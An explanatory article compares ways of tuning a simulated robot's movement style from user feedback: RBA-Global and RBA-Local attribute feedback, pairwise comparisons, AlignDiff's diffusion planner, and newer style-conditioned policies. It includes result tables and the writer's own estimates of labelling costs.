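Since users never touch the attribute scores, Guan and colleagues reasoned that a system might do without them. Their second version, RBA-Local, has no measuring network. It starts from the clip the user has just seen, which they call the anchor, and trains a reward to favour a clip in which the named attribute has changed by a small but noticeable amount and everything else has stayed the same.

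The builder supplies pairs of clips for this. One pair might consist of an ordinary walk and a slightly softer walk with the same step size, labelled "softness, up". During training, the system compares the softer walk with a clip drawn at random from the collection, and the reward learns to score the softer walk higher. If $\tau_c$ is the anchor, $\tau_t$ the edited clip and $\tau_n$ the random one, then

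$$P[\tau_t\succ\tau_n\mid\alpha,h,\tau_c]=\frac{\exp R(\tau_t)}{\exp R(\tau_t)+\exp R(\tau_n)},$$

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau} r\big(s,e_\alpha,h,\phi(\tau_c)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the direction of the change, up or down, and $\phi(\tau_c)$ is a summary of the anchor. The summary comes from a recurrent network that reads the anchor's states in order and is trained along with the reward.

The random clips are meant as examples of bad edits for training the reward. Most of them will differ from the anchor by too much, or in the wrong attribute. Few will be almost identical to it, so the reward is rarely trained to reject an edit that changes nothing. This may be one reason why RBA-Local sometimes repeated the anchor in tests when it should have changed it.

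The night-time request takes five clips with RBA-Local if each edit moves the walk by one band. Starting from the same middling walk, the owner asks for "softer" three times and "smaller steps" once, then approves the fifth clip.

### How the two versions compare

RBA-Global becomes harder to train as the number of attributes grows. Its target list needs an entry for every attribute, and its reward has to rank clips correctly for every combination of strengths. Two attributes with ten bands each make 100 combinations, and five make 100,000. Adding an attribute later lengthens the list, so the builder would have to retrain the reward network. RBA-Local takes one attribute at a time, so its input stays the same size however many attributes it covers. Guan and colleagues hope this could lead to a single large model of many behavioural concepts.

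RBA-Global is usually faster for the user. From the middle of a ten-band range, RBA-Local may need five edits, or six clips, while RBA-Global's binary search needs at most four clips. With a hundred bands, RBA-Local could need fifty edits, while binary search would still finish within seven clips. But RBA-Local can be faster when the user is nearly satisfied. An owner who likes the current walk but wants it slightly softer needs only one edit, whereas a new binary search would start at the midpoint of the whole range. RBA-Local also lets people go back by asking for "less soft" after any number of "softer" edits.

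The builder has a much harder job collecting training clips for RBA-Local than for RBA-Global, which can use any varied set. For RBA-Local, the builder must find pairs that differ slightly in one attribute and hardly at all in the others. If 200 clips are spread at random over two attributes with ten bands each, about 700 of the 19,900 possible pairs are one band apart in one attribute and in the same band for the other. With four attributes, only about 14 pairs would qualify. RBA-Local copes better with many attributes at its input, but each added attribute makes suitable training pairs scarcer, unless the builder can produce matching clips on purpose.

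Somebody must also decide what counts as a small but noticeable change, which Guan and colleagues admit can be fairly subjective. *Just Noticeable Differences* (2015) points out the same problem with photographs, where two pictures can look different even when people judge an attribute, such as how serious a face is, to be equally strong in both. If the builder notices smaller differences than the owner does, the owner may ask for a softer walk and see no change.

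RBA-Local needed around 200 labelled pairs to learn two attributes. This number isn't comparable to the 200 clips for RBA-Global, since a carefully matched pair takes more work than a clip in a sorted list.

### Naming an attribute by number or in words

In both versions, the network needs a code $e_\alpha$ for the attribute the user means. The simplest is a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the attribute's position and 0 everywhere else. With two attributes, softness could be $(1,0)$ and step size $(0,1)$. A one-hot vector contains no information about what the attribute's name means, so the network cannot use it to relate "softness" to "quietness".

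The alternative is a sentence embedding, in which a language model called Sentence-BERT turns a description of the attribute into 768 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Guan and colleagues doubled the width of their networks' layers to handle the longer input. In their tests, neither kind of input was consistently better.

The experiments used the sentence embedding of each known attribute only as a replacement for its one-hot vector, so they don't show that an owner could say "quieter" to a system whose builder had labelled only "softness". Sentence embeddings might eventually allow this, but Guan and colleagues leave making better use of similarities in meaning to future work. Even then, a word would work only if it were close in meaning to something the builder had labelled, because the embeddings come from text, which doesn't show how a particular robot moves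 when it is being gentle.

### Why the system didn't find the attributes by itself

The builder's labels would be unnecessary if a network could discover softness and step size from unlabelled clips. Guan and colleagues tried this with C-DSVAE, a method for video and sound from *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* (Bai, Wang and Gomes, 2021). The method compresses each recording into a short code and learns to rebuild the recording from that code. Guan and colleagues hoped that individual numbers in the code would match attributes. The network did group clips that looked alike, but it had trouble with subtle differences. It also didn't arrange the behaviours in any meaningful order, which is necessary for a user to turn an attribute up or down.

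One reason is that Bai and colleagues designed the method to separate what stays constant in a recording from what changes, such as a cartoon character's clothes from its movements. They train the network on altered copies of each recording. Shuffling the frames disrupts the movement but keeps the clothes, while distorting the colours changes how the clothes look but keeps the movement. This does little to separate a walking robot's softness from its step size, because both are properties of its movement.

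More generally, Bai and colleagues note that it is hard to make each number in a code stand for one property without strict assumptions about the data, because infinitely many codes may explain the data equally well. For example, one number could store softness plus step size, and another could store softness minus step size. Adding them gives twice the softness, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the step size. The network could therefore rebuild every clip as accurately from this code as from one that kept the two properties separate, so learning to rebuild clips would not by itself favour the code that matches people's words.

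Guan and colleagues conclude that behavioural attributes need labels. Their single attempt with one method is thin evidence on its own, but a more recent study of traffic points the same way. In *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment*, Cao, Schumann and colleagues (2025) used a network that predicts how road users will move from a hidden code. They raised one number in the code through nine values and checked whether the predicted speed rose each time. Without any supervision, it failed to rise at one or more steps for 82% of road users, and the average predicted speed stayed between 6.32 and 6.34 metres per second. They then trained the network by comparing pairs of its predictions, one from a lower value and one from a higher value, and penalised it when the lower value gave the faster prediction. This cut the failures to 0.1% and widened the range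 of average speeds to between 3.74 and 8.76 metres per second.

This contrast slightly overstates the advantage of comparisons. Cao and colleagues tested only the first of the 32 numbers in the unsupervised code, and another might have followed speed more closely. The 0.1% comes from the best of three training runs, and some runs never learned the order. A program also calculated the speeds exactly, which gave the network more information than a person saying "faster" would. In some runs, comparing only 5% of the generated pairs was enough, but the network generates new pairs throughout training, so a builder can't use this percentage to work out how many clips a person would have to label.

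## Relative Behavioral Attributes: the test against comparisons

Guan and colleagues tested how much effort their labelled attributes save the end user. In four simulated settings, they counted the answers needed to reach a chosen behaviour with attribute feedback and with comparisons. On the walking robot, attribute feedback took about 4 answers and comparisons took about 85. These counts leave out the builder's labels. The two methods differed in both the type of answer and what the system had learned beforehand, so the experiment can't show directly which difference saved the effort.

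### Twenty targets and a simulated user

The four settings have nine attributes between them:

- A two-legged household robot varies its step size and the softness of its walk.
- An arm lifts objects at different speeds and more or less unsteadily, as a child or an elderly person might lift something heavy.
- A car changes lanes with sharper or gentler steering, and with more or less distance to the car behind.
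- A virtual snake moves by folding and stretching its body. Its attributes are the width of its bends, how far it compresses its body, and its speed.

The car's system works from images, which allowed Guan and colleagues to check that their methods can handle them.

In each setting, Relative Behavioral Attributes drew 20 targets at random, such as a particular combination of softness and step size. None of the targets appeared in the builder's clips. A program simulated the user and gave feedback until the agent's behaviour was within a set tolerance of the target. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten bands. If the agent had not reached the target after 500 answers, the trial counted as a failure.

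For the walking robot, the program judged softness by the same measurements of speed that Guan and colleagues had used to create the clips, so the builder and the user had exactly the same definition of "soft". A real owner might care more about a creaking floorboard than about foot speed, and we can't tell from the experiment how well the search would work for that owner.

People also can't always see small differences that a program can measure. In a study for *DAPPER* (2025), people watched a video of a walking robot with a particular body height and tilt, then chose which of two other clips was closer to it or answered "Can't decide". The researchers used these responses to set how different two clips must be before their simulated user states a preference. Guan and colleagues describe no such threshold.

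Testing only with programs is common in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024 that found researchers had tested fewer than half of them with people other than themselves.

### A stronger version of the comparison method

The comparison method in this test came from the 2017 experiments and PEBBLE, but Guan and colleagues made it stronger. Normally the agent has to practise again whenever new answers change the reward model. Here, the researchers ran the policies that had created the builder's clips to produce a large set of recordings. After each comparison, they used the recording that the reward model scored highest as the agent's new behaviour.

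The reward model therefore only had to pick out the right recording, and the agent never had to learn a movement from scratch. Guan and colleagues also tried different ways of choosing the comparisons and tried reusing reward models from earlier training. They report only the best result for each setting.

### How many answers each method needed

The table gives the percentage of the 20 targets each method reached, followed by the average number of answers. "Named by sentence" means the system received a sentence embedding of the attribute's description instead of the attribute's position in a list.

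| Method | Walking robot | Lifting arm | Lane change | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global | 100%, 3.75 | 100%, 2.8 | 95%, 3.95 | 85%, 4.17 |
| RBA-Global, named by sentence | 95%, 3.78 | 100%, 2.5 | 100%, 3.05 | 80%, 6.38 |
| RBA-Local | 95%, 5.47 | 70%, 12.23 | 70%, 7.07 | 55%, 6.45 |
| RBA-Local, named by sentence | 90%, 5.16 | 80%, 10.75 | 90%, 5.78 | 60%, 4.17 |
| Comparisons | 100%, 84.6 | 60%, 159.5 | 100%, 162.3 | 5%, not given |

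RBA-Global needed about 1/23 as many answers as the comparison method on the walking robot, and about 1/41 as many on the lane change. The comparison method reached all 20 targets in both settings, while RBA-Global missed one in the lane change. RBA-Global was more reliable with the lifting arm, where the comparison method reached only 12 targets, and with the snake, where it reached one.

The averages include only successful trials, so methods that fail often look better than they are. If every failed trial counted as 500 answers, the average for comparisons on the lifting arm would rise from 160 to 296. RBA-Global's average on the lane change would rise from 4 to 29 because of its single failure. That probably overstates the feedback RBA-Global needs, since a person would notice that the car had stopped responding long before the 500th request.

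The number of comparisons also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 80 on the walking robot and 184 on the lane change, about as large as the averages. With 20 trials, though, this variation doesn't change the main result. Even if the true average for the walking robot were two standard errors lower, at about 49, learning from comparisons would still take 13 times as many answers as RBA-Global.

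The gap is less dramatic when measured in time. At the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took in 2017, 85 comparisons would take 4 to 7 minutes, and the lane change would take 8 to 14. Many owners would tolerate this once, but these counts would apply only to a system that already had a large set of suitable recordings.

### Asking for finer control

Guan and colleagues then made the target five to ten times more precise, which divides each attribute into roughly 25 to 100 bands. The table shows results for the versions that identify attributes by their position in a list.

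| Method | Walking robot | Lifting arm | Lane change | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global | 70%, 7.29 | 80%, 7.00 | 60%, 6.75 | 55%, 8.00 |
| RBA-Local | 40%, 9.37 | 45%, 19.44 | 25%, 5.00 | 30%, 8.16 |
| Comparisons | 35%, 288.0 | 15%, 81.33 | 35%, 286.22 | 5%, not given |

Bands five to ten times narrower should require two or three more halvings in RBA-Global's binary search, and the average number of answers rose by three or four, close to what was expected. The narrower bands hurt the success rate much more. On the walking robot, the search missed 6 of the 20 targets, after missing none with the wider bands.

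Averaging only over successful trials can be misleading. When the lifting-arm task became harder, the average for comparisons fell from 160 answers to 81, because only three trials succeeded and they happened to be quick.

RBA-Local had a particular disadvantage in the stricter test. Its training pairs show the smallest change that the builder considered noticeable, but the test required smaller changes. If each request for "softer" changes the walk by one noticeable step, the robot may overshoot the target.

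### Where the search gets stuck

Both versions failed more often when the target was near an extreme, such as a very soft or very reckless movement. This matters for the owner who wants the robot to be quiet at night, because they may well want it to walk almost as softly as it can.

In one failed trial, the simulated user kept asking for larger steps. RBA-Global raised its target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps did not get larger. Binary search cannot easily recover from this, because each request moves the target halfway towards the top of the remaining range, so the changes keep shrinking. If the first few changes don't affect the reward, the smaller ones that follow are unlikely to.

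Attributes can also interfere with each other. When the car was steering very gently, the system could not increase the distance between it and the car behind. Similarly, when a robot was taking very large steps and the user asked for a softer walk, RBA-Local produced the same walk again.

RBA-Global has two learned parts, either of which could have caused its failures. The measuring network might have measured a walk's softness inaccurately, or the reward network might have failed to produce the requested softness. Guan and colleagues checked the first possibility by plotting the network's measurements against the formulas that stood in for the true attribute strengths. The two rose together even at the extremes, sometimes almost in a straight line, so the researchers concluded that the reward network was mainly responsible.

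This makes sense, because the measuring network learns only one ordering of clips per attribute, while the reward network needs a different ordering for every possible target. More labels from the builder might do little to prevent these failures, since the reward network trains on labels the system generates itself. Guan and colleagues suggest better training methods and more expressive networks instead.

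RBA-Local's lower success rate may have a similar cause. Guan and colleagues suspect that it performs worse because it has to interpret a whole recording, an attribute and a direction before it can reward the right edit.

### When the builder's labels pay for themselves

Four answers per user are enough only because somebody has already ordered about 200 clips by two attributes. Guan and colleagues note that this effort is spread over later users, but they don't calculate how many users it takes to make up for it. The arithmetic below uses their averages but is not theirs.

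Each user of the walking robot gives 3.75 answers on average, about 81 fewer than the 84.6 needed with comparisons. If each of the 200 clips counts as one label, the method needs less feedback in total from the third user onward. With three users, the builder and users give 211 labels and answers, compared with 254 answers from three users who make comparisons.

Counting one label per clip understates the feedback needed, because ordering a clip means judging it against others. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) derives the number of comparisons needed for a full sort from the $n!$ possible orders of $n$ items. For 200 clips, this gives $\log_2(200!)\approx1{,}245$ comparisons per attribute, or about 2,500 for both.

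| How the builder orders 200 clips by two attributes | Judgements | Break-even, walking robot | Break-even, lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per clip | 200 | 3rd user | 2nd user |
| Each clip placed in one of ten bands for each attribute | 400 | 5th user | 3rd user |
| A full sort by pairwise comparison | About 2,500 | 31st user | 16th user |

The system probably doesn't need a full sort. Guan and colleagues report the number of labelled clips but not the number of pairs, which could be anywhere in this range.

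A "user" here means one request. An owner who wants a quiet walk at night, a brisk one in the morning and a slow one near the baby makes three requests, so a single household could save enough feedback to offset 200 labels, but would be unlikely to offset 2,500.

For a company with a thousand customers, labelling is little work compared with what it saves. Even the full sort takes only a few hours, and would save those customers about 81,000 answers if each made one request. But for an owner who has to label 200 clips for a new attribute to fulfil one request, the labelling would be more work than making 85 comparisons.

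These totals exclude the work of creating the clips. Including it would not change the difference between the two methods in this experiment, because the comparison method used policies from the same source. But the work would matter to someone choosing between attribute feedback and the ordinary comparison method, which can start without clips.

### Why comparisons needed so many answers

The comparison method needed 85 answers on the walking robot, which can't be explained simply by "the left one" being a less informative answer than "softer". Seven ideal yes-or-no answers could tell apart the 100 combinations of ten softness levels and ten step sizes. Identifying one of 100 targets takes 6.6 bits, so each comparison contributed less than a tenth of a bit on average.

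Suppose the owner instead watched random recordings, spread evenly over all the combinations, until one was right. With five to ten bands per attribute, this would take 25 to 100 recordings on average. The comparison method was therefore roughly as slow as random browsing on the walking robot, and slower on the lane change. This benchmark is rough, because the real recordings may not have been spread so evenly, but it suggests that the reward model was learning very little of use from each answer.

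The likely reason is that the reward model had no information showing that the user cared only about softness and step size. RBA-Global had already learned this from the builder's labels, so it only had to determine the desired softness and step size.

If learning beforehand matters this much, it should also help a system that uses ordinary comparisons. Two experiments from 2022 found that it does.

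Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on ten earlier robot-arm tasks before teaching it a new one. They searched for starting weights that a few training steps could adapt to any of the earlier tasks. On a new task, the system returns to these weights after each batch of comparisons and adapts them to all the comparisons so far. With a twentieth of the most comparisons PEBBLE was given for each task, the method matched training on the true reward in five of six new tasks. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons.

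The twentyfold saving is close to the difference between RBA-Global and comparisons on the walking robot, although the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much. Hejna and Sadigh achieved it while still using comparisons. Like Guan and colleagues, they moved some of the work to an earlier stage. The earlier tasks also needed comparisons, but a program generated those from known rewards.

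Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of comparisons to ten in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*. Their system first learns a policy that can pursue many goals, such as running in different directions, and represents each goal with a short code. It also learns to predict which of two clips somebody with a given goal would prefer. For a new user, the system draws a pool of possible codes and uses the user's comparisons to find the one that best matches their goal.

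Ren and colleagues compare this to a guessing game in which some of the yes-or-no answers may be wrong. Their system counts how many answers each code contradicts and calculates how many ways the code could still be right, whereas a simple binary search would discard a code after one contradiction. Suppose there are ten questions and up to two of the answers may be wrong. After four questions, a code with no contradictions could still have zero, one or two wrong answers among the remaining six, which gives $1+6+15=22$ possibilities. A code with one contradiction has $1+6=7$, a code with two has 1, and a code with three is ruled out. The system chooses the next question to split the total number of possibilities as evenly as possible.

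This method was more robust than simple binary search when 20% of a simulated user's answers were wrong, and equally good when none were. It also worked with a person, who made mistakes 6.2% of the time. But the person's job was easier than judging a robot's walk, because they saw each path on a flat chart next to an arrow showing the assigned goal. Two of the three tasks also had only two possible goals, forwards and backwards, so one correct answer could tell them apart.

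### The missing control

Guan and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by adding a condition that kept RBA-Global's learned attributes and changed only how the user gives feedback. Instead of asking for "softer", the user would see two clips and choose the one closer to what they want.

Jamieson and Nowak give a familiar example of this search, in which an optician shows a patient one lens after another and asks "better or worse?" There are millions of possible prescriptions, but a few answers are enough because the optician knows how prescriptions vary.

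The mathematics for such a search already existed. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, represent both the items and the user's ideal as points in the same space. If the ideal is $w$, the probability that the user chooses item $p$ over item $q$ is

$$P(p\text{ over }q)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k\,(\lVert w-q\rVert^2-\lVert w-p\rVert^2)\big)},$$

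where a larger $k$ means a more reliable user. The user tends to choose the closer item, and each answer divides the space along the line halfway between the two.

Suppose softness and step size both run from −10 to 10, and the owner's ideal walk has a softness of 7 and a step size of −1. The first two clips both have a step size of 0, but one has a softness of 5 and the other −5. Their squared distances from the ideal are 5 and 145. With $k$ set to 0.05, the owner almost certainly picks the softer clip, which rules out the half of the space with negative softness. The next two clips both have a softness of 5, but their step sizes are −5 and 5. Their squared distances are 20 and 40, so the owner picks the clip with smaller steps with a probability of 0.73. If they do, a quarter of the space remains.

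With RBA-Global, the owner could get that far in one answer, "softer, smaller steps". An attribute answer can therefore replace two ideal comparisons when there are two attributes, or three when there are three. This advantage is real but much smaller than a factor of 23.

If the comparison search took seven answers, the learned attributes would cut the feedback needed on the walking robot by a factor of 12 (from 84.6 to 7), and the richer answers would cut it by a further factor of slightly less than 2 (from 7 to 3.75). Seven is optimistic because people make mistakes. To guarantee finding one of 100 targets when up to two answers may be wrong, a search needs at least 14 comparisons. With 14, the learned attributes would still make the larger difference, a factor of about 6 compared with 3.7 for the richer answers. The richer answers would make the larger difference only if the search needed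 more than about 18 comparisons.

These figures are estimates, and only the experiment could test them. The reward network's failures would also affect a comparison search, because the network would have to produce the clips at each point. People might also find it hard to say which of two walks is closer to an ideal when one has the right softness and the other the right step size.

*Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (2026) comes close to the control experiment that RBA needs. In the study, 40 people looked for target wheel designs by repeatedly choosing the best match from four suggestions. Each person searched both the original space of nine design parameters and a learned space with five dimensions. Because the type of answer stayed the same, the study tests the value of the learned space. The control for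 RBA would instead compare two types of answer in the same learned space.

A comparison search would need the builder's labels as much as attribute feedback does. Canal and colleagues tested their search with simulated users on a map of 10,000 foods, built from 958,479 earlier judgements about which foods were similar. They leave those judgements out when they count the feedback the search needs, much as the count of four answers leaves out the ordering of 200 clips.

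If a comparison search worked well, the builder could offer both kinds of feedback with one set of labels. An owner could ask for a softer walk, or choose between pairs of clips if they can't say what is wrong. Choosing between clips would only help if the problem lay in an attribute the builder had labelled.

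## AlignDiff: adjusting attributes without retraining

RBA-Global needs four answers from the user, but that count leaves out the time the user waits while the robot retrains after each one. Guan and colleagues avoided this delay in their test by searching a stock of recordings. In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object that real users would face "constant fine-tuning or even retraining" whenever they changed their minds.

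AlignDiff also argues that RBA has difficulty detecting properties like limping, which depend on the order of leg movements, because it judges behaviour one step at a time.

The objection that RBA needs retraining applies more to how people would use its reward than to the reward itself, because a builder could train a single policy in advance to follow the reward for any target. Dong and colleagues built such a policy to compare with their own system, so their experiments mostly test whether a different kind of model follows requests more accurately.

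### Scoring whole clips

Dong and colleagues hired 100 crowd workers to compare pairs of three-second clips. For each attribute, the workers chose the clip that showed more of it or answered "equal". They labelled 4,000 pairs for each of three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The walker's five attributes are speed, torso height, stride length, preference for one leg and "humanness". If the workers judged all five for every pair, as their instructions suggest, they made 20,000 judgements for the walker alone.

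A transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, learns from these answers using the Bradley-Terry model, applied separately to each attribute. It takes in a whole clip at once and outputs one strength per attribute. Dong and colleagues rescale the strengths so that the weakest example in the recordings scores 0 and the strongest scores 1.

AlignDiff then uses this scorer to label all the recordings, which for the walker means 3.2 million steps cut into 32-step pieces. This gives a large collection of movements labelled with attribute strengths, although people judged only a small part of it.

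### Generating movement from noise

The next component is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into something that resembles its training data. Diffusion models are best known for generating images. Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Planning*, trace the use of these models in planning to Diffuser, a 2022 system that generates all the steps of a trajectory together.

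During training, a program takes a recorded piece of movement $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\xi_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\xi_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\xi_t$ falls as $t$ rises, so little of the recording remains by the last of the 200 noise levels. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy version and the recording's attribute strengths.

Suppose one number in the recording is a knee angle of 0.8, $\xi_t$ is 0.25 and the noise is 1. The noisy value is $0.5\times0.8+0.866\times1=1.266$. If the network correctly predicts noise of 1, removing it recovers the original angle: $(1.266-0.866)/0.5=0.8$. If it predicts 0.9, the recovered angle is 0.97.

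To produce a new movement, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in stages, 10 for the hopper and walker and 20 for the humanoid. It holds the robot's current state fixed throughout, so the plan begins from that state.

The requested strengths influence every stage. The system makes two predictions, one with the request and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

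$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{with}}-w\,\epsilon_{\text{without}}.$$

With $w=1.5$, the value Dong and colleagues chose, predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 become $2.5\times0.6-1.5\times0.4=0.9$. A larger $w$ makes the robot respond faster to a changed request, but may produce plans it can't carry out.

The system generates several candidate plans, and the scorer picks the one whose attribute strengths are closest to the request. The robot takes the first action of that plan, then the system plans again from the new state. When the owner asks for something else, only the numbers in the request change, so the robot can respond without further training.

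### Leaving some attributes free

An owner who asks for a softer walk may not care about speed. Each request therefore includes a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for every attribute that matters and a 0 for every attribute the robot may choose freely. The scorer picks the plan $\tau$ with the smallest

$$\lVert (v-\zeta(\tau))\circ m\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ lists the requested strengths, $\zeta(\tau)$ lists the plan's strengths, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

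Suppose the owner wants a softness of 0.8 and a step size of 0.3, and leaves speed free. A plan with strengths of 0.75 and 0.35 has a squared distance of 0.005, and one with 0.6 and 0.3 has 0.04. The system picks the first plan, even if it is much faster than the second.

The diffusion model needs the mask too, but if the mask set speed to 0, the network couldn't distinguish "any speed" from "as slow as possible". Dong and colleagues therefore divide each attribute into 100 levels and give each level its own code, including the lowest. The mask blanks out the whole code. They train with random masks so that the network learns to handle many combinations of free and fixed attributes. On the walker, replacing this arrangement with plain zeros lowered the matching score from 0.621 to 0.544.

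### Whether people can see the difference

To calculate that matching score, a program gives the robot random targets and masks, and the scorer measures how far the robot's behaviour is from each target. The program then plots the share of trials that fall within each margin of error, and the score is the area under the curve. With human labels, AlignDiff averaged 0.465 over the three robots, against 0.333 for the best competitor. AlignDiff also uses this scorer to choose its plans, which probably gives it an advantage.

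A test with people avoids this problem. Dong and colleagues set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, shuffled the three resulting videos and asked people to sort them by strength. They collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people. The table shows how often people sorted the videos correctly.

| Robot | AlignDiff, labels from people | AlignDiff, labels from scripts | Best competitor, labels from people |
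|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95% | 85% | 33% |
| Walker | 94% | 70% | 59% |
| Humanoid | 66% | 66% | 28% |
| Average | 85% | 74% | 25% |

The policy trained on an RBA-style reward had the highest average of any competitor, 25%, doing well on the walker but failing completely on the humanoid. Guessing would give 17%, since three videos have six possible orders. Some competitors scored below that because people could answer "None" when they couldn't tell.

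The large gap is good evidence that AlignDiff produces visibly different behaviour on request. But the test used widely spaced settings, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a change from 0.5 to 0.6. Even with this spacing, people put the humanoid's videos in the wrong order, or couldn't order them, a third of the time. AlignDiff's matching score for the humanoid was also low, at 0.313, although its competitors did worse.

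Labels from people worked better than labels from scripts on the hopper and walker, even for properties such as speed that a script can measure exactly. Dong and colleagues attribute this to human intuition. A simpler possibility is that scripts record differences between clips that are too small to see, while people label those clips equal. The instructions for stride length also told workers to mark a robot down for falling or shaking, so their labels partly measured stability.

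These experiments are weaker evidence that AlignDiff is better than RBA, because Dong and colleagues built the RBA baselines themselves. On the walker with scripted labels, their reconstruction of RBA scored 0.293, the improved version with a trained policy scored 0.445, and AlignDiff scored 0.621. The reconstruction chooses one action at a time from a library of policies, each trained for a particular way of moving. The original instead samples a large set of complete recordings, according to a note in RBA's code that Dong and colleagues quote. Switching between policies mid-stride is a harder test, and they made it harder still by starting from random positions, where these policies behave erratically.

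The experiments also leave the objection to step-by-step scoring largely untested. All the main competing methods learned from the same whole-clip scorer, and no experiment replaced it with a sum of scores for separate states to measure the loss in accuracy.

### An attribute that only people could label

A script can measure a walker's speed or torso height from the simulator, but there is no formula for humanness. People also agree less about humanness than about the other attributes. Three workers returned to label the same 100 pairs, and all three agreed on 72% of pairs for humanness and 84% for speed. Humanness also takes more labels to learn. The scorer correctly predicted 79% of people's humanness answers on new pairs when trained on 800 labels and 88% when trained on 3,200, while its accuracy on speed barely changed.

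With humanness at 0.9, the walker runs much like a person. At 0.5 it looks as though it has an injured leg, and at 0.1 it shuffles in tiny steps. The humanoid walks at 0.9, hops on one leg at 0.5, and collapses and convulses at 0.1. Few owners would want less humanness, but the attribute could help keep a walk looking natural while softness and step size change. RBA had no explicit way to do this. With AlignDiff, an owner could hold humanness at 0.9 and adjust the other two.

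AI models may now be able to supply some of these labels. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the naturalness of generated videos of four-legged robots, and its scores ranked three video generators in the same order as people's ratings did. Ranking three generators by their average scores is much easier than judging individual pairs of clips, so this doesn't show that a model could replace the crowd workers.

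### Fewer labels and worse recordings

Dong and colleagues tested how many labels the method needs on the hopper, using scripted answers.

| Labels | Matching score |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.628 |
| 2,000 | 0.621 |
| 500 | 0.526 |

Cutting the labels by 80% did almost no harm for the hopper, but this is the easiest case because it has only two attributes and both are easy to measure. The humanness results suggest that the same cut would do more harm for an abstract attribute.

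Even 2,000 labels is ten times the 200 clips that Guan and colleagues labelled, although the two counts measure different work. If each request saved about 81 answers, as with RBA on the walking robot, the number of answers saved would match the 4,000 labels at around the 50th request.

The noise test covered poor recordings, not mistaken answers. When Dong and colleagues mixed random movements into the walker's data, AlignDiff's matching score fell from 0.634 to 0.559 with 20% noise and to 0.384 with 50%. It still scored higher than the other methods, but at 50% noise the best of them was close behind at 0.305.

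### How many requests a user would need

Dong and colleagues tested how well the robot meets a target already expressed as a number. They didn't measure how many adjustments a person makes before they are satisfied, and an owner who wants a softer walk doesn't know whether that means 0.6 or 0.8. Guan and colleagues did count the answers needed to find the target.

AlignDiff accepts requests in everyday language. A language model matches a sentence such as "Please run faster" to the most similar one on a prepared list. The match identifies which attribute to change and whether to raise or lower it. "Faster" moves the speed value halfway from its current setting to 1, and "slower" cuts it in half.

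This rule can prevent a user from ever reaching the right setting. Suppose the speed is 0.5 and the user wants 0.6. "Faster" gives 0.75, which is too fast, and "slower" then gives 0.375, which is slower than the starting speed. If the user keeps correcting it, the speed ends up alternating between about 0.67 and 0.33. RBA-Global's binary search would instead keep the range between 0.5 and 0.75 and try 0.625 next. Combining that search with AlignDiff's planner might require about as few answers as RBA-Global without the retraining, but this is untested.

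People can change their request while the robot is moving. In one demonstration, a person used instructions such as "squat down" and "bigger stride" to guide the walker over gaps and past obstacles, although it had trained only on ordinary movement.

### Slow planning and missing behaviour

With 10 stages of noise removal, AlignDiff took 0.286 seconds to plan each action. The clips shown to workers played at about 30 actions per second, so planning was more than eight times too slow to keep up. Using five stages halved the time and hardly affected the matching score. Three stages took 0.089 seconds per action, which was still too slow, and lost more accuracy.

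An owner previewing walks in a simulator might not mind waiting about half a minute for a clip of 100 actions, but a real robot can't pause for a quarter of a second mid-step. Some of the same researchers later developed DiffuserLite to bring this kind of planning closer to real time. Ubukata and colleagues describe it as planning roughly first and then filling in the details.

The method also depends on the behaviour in its recordings. It can combine familiar attributes in new ways, as it did on the walker with some combinations of speed and torso height missing from the data. But a strength of 1 means the strongest example recorded, so the owner cannot request a walk softer than the softest one in the recordings. To get enough variety, Dong and colleagues first trained 32 policies for the walker and 40 for the humanoid, with different target speeds and heights. AlignDiff avoids retraining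 for each request, but it needs much more training beforehand.

### Newer policies with adjustable styles

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 also let people change a robot's style without retraining. Many replace the crowd workers with formulas. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026) use short programs to label each moment of a recording, for example as "slow" or "fast". Their policy learns from those recordings which actions lead towards a requested style, even if the style only appears later. In their hardest test, a simulated humanoid started on the floor and might have to stand up before it could run. The humanoid showed the requested style 83.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the best earlier method they tested. Each policy follows only one type of style at a time, so combining "softer"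 with "smaller steps" would require further work.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained a simulated humanoid with five adjustable styles: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They measured how much changing one style disturbs the others, which the AlignDiff tests did not. In one simulation framework, adding up all the rewards before training gave the strongest response. With this method, raising a style's weight by 0.1 increased its score by about 0.045 and changed each of the others by about 0.029 on average. Keeping the rewards separate until later in the calculation reduced the disturbance to 0.011 but also reduced the intended response to 0.023. Some disturbance is unavoidable because the five weights must add up to one, so raising one takes weight from the rest.

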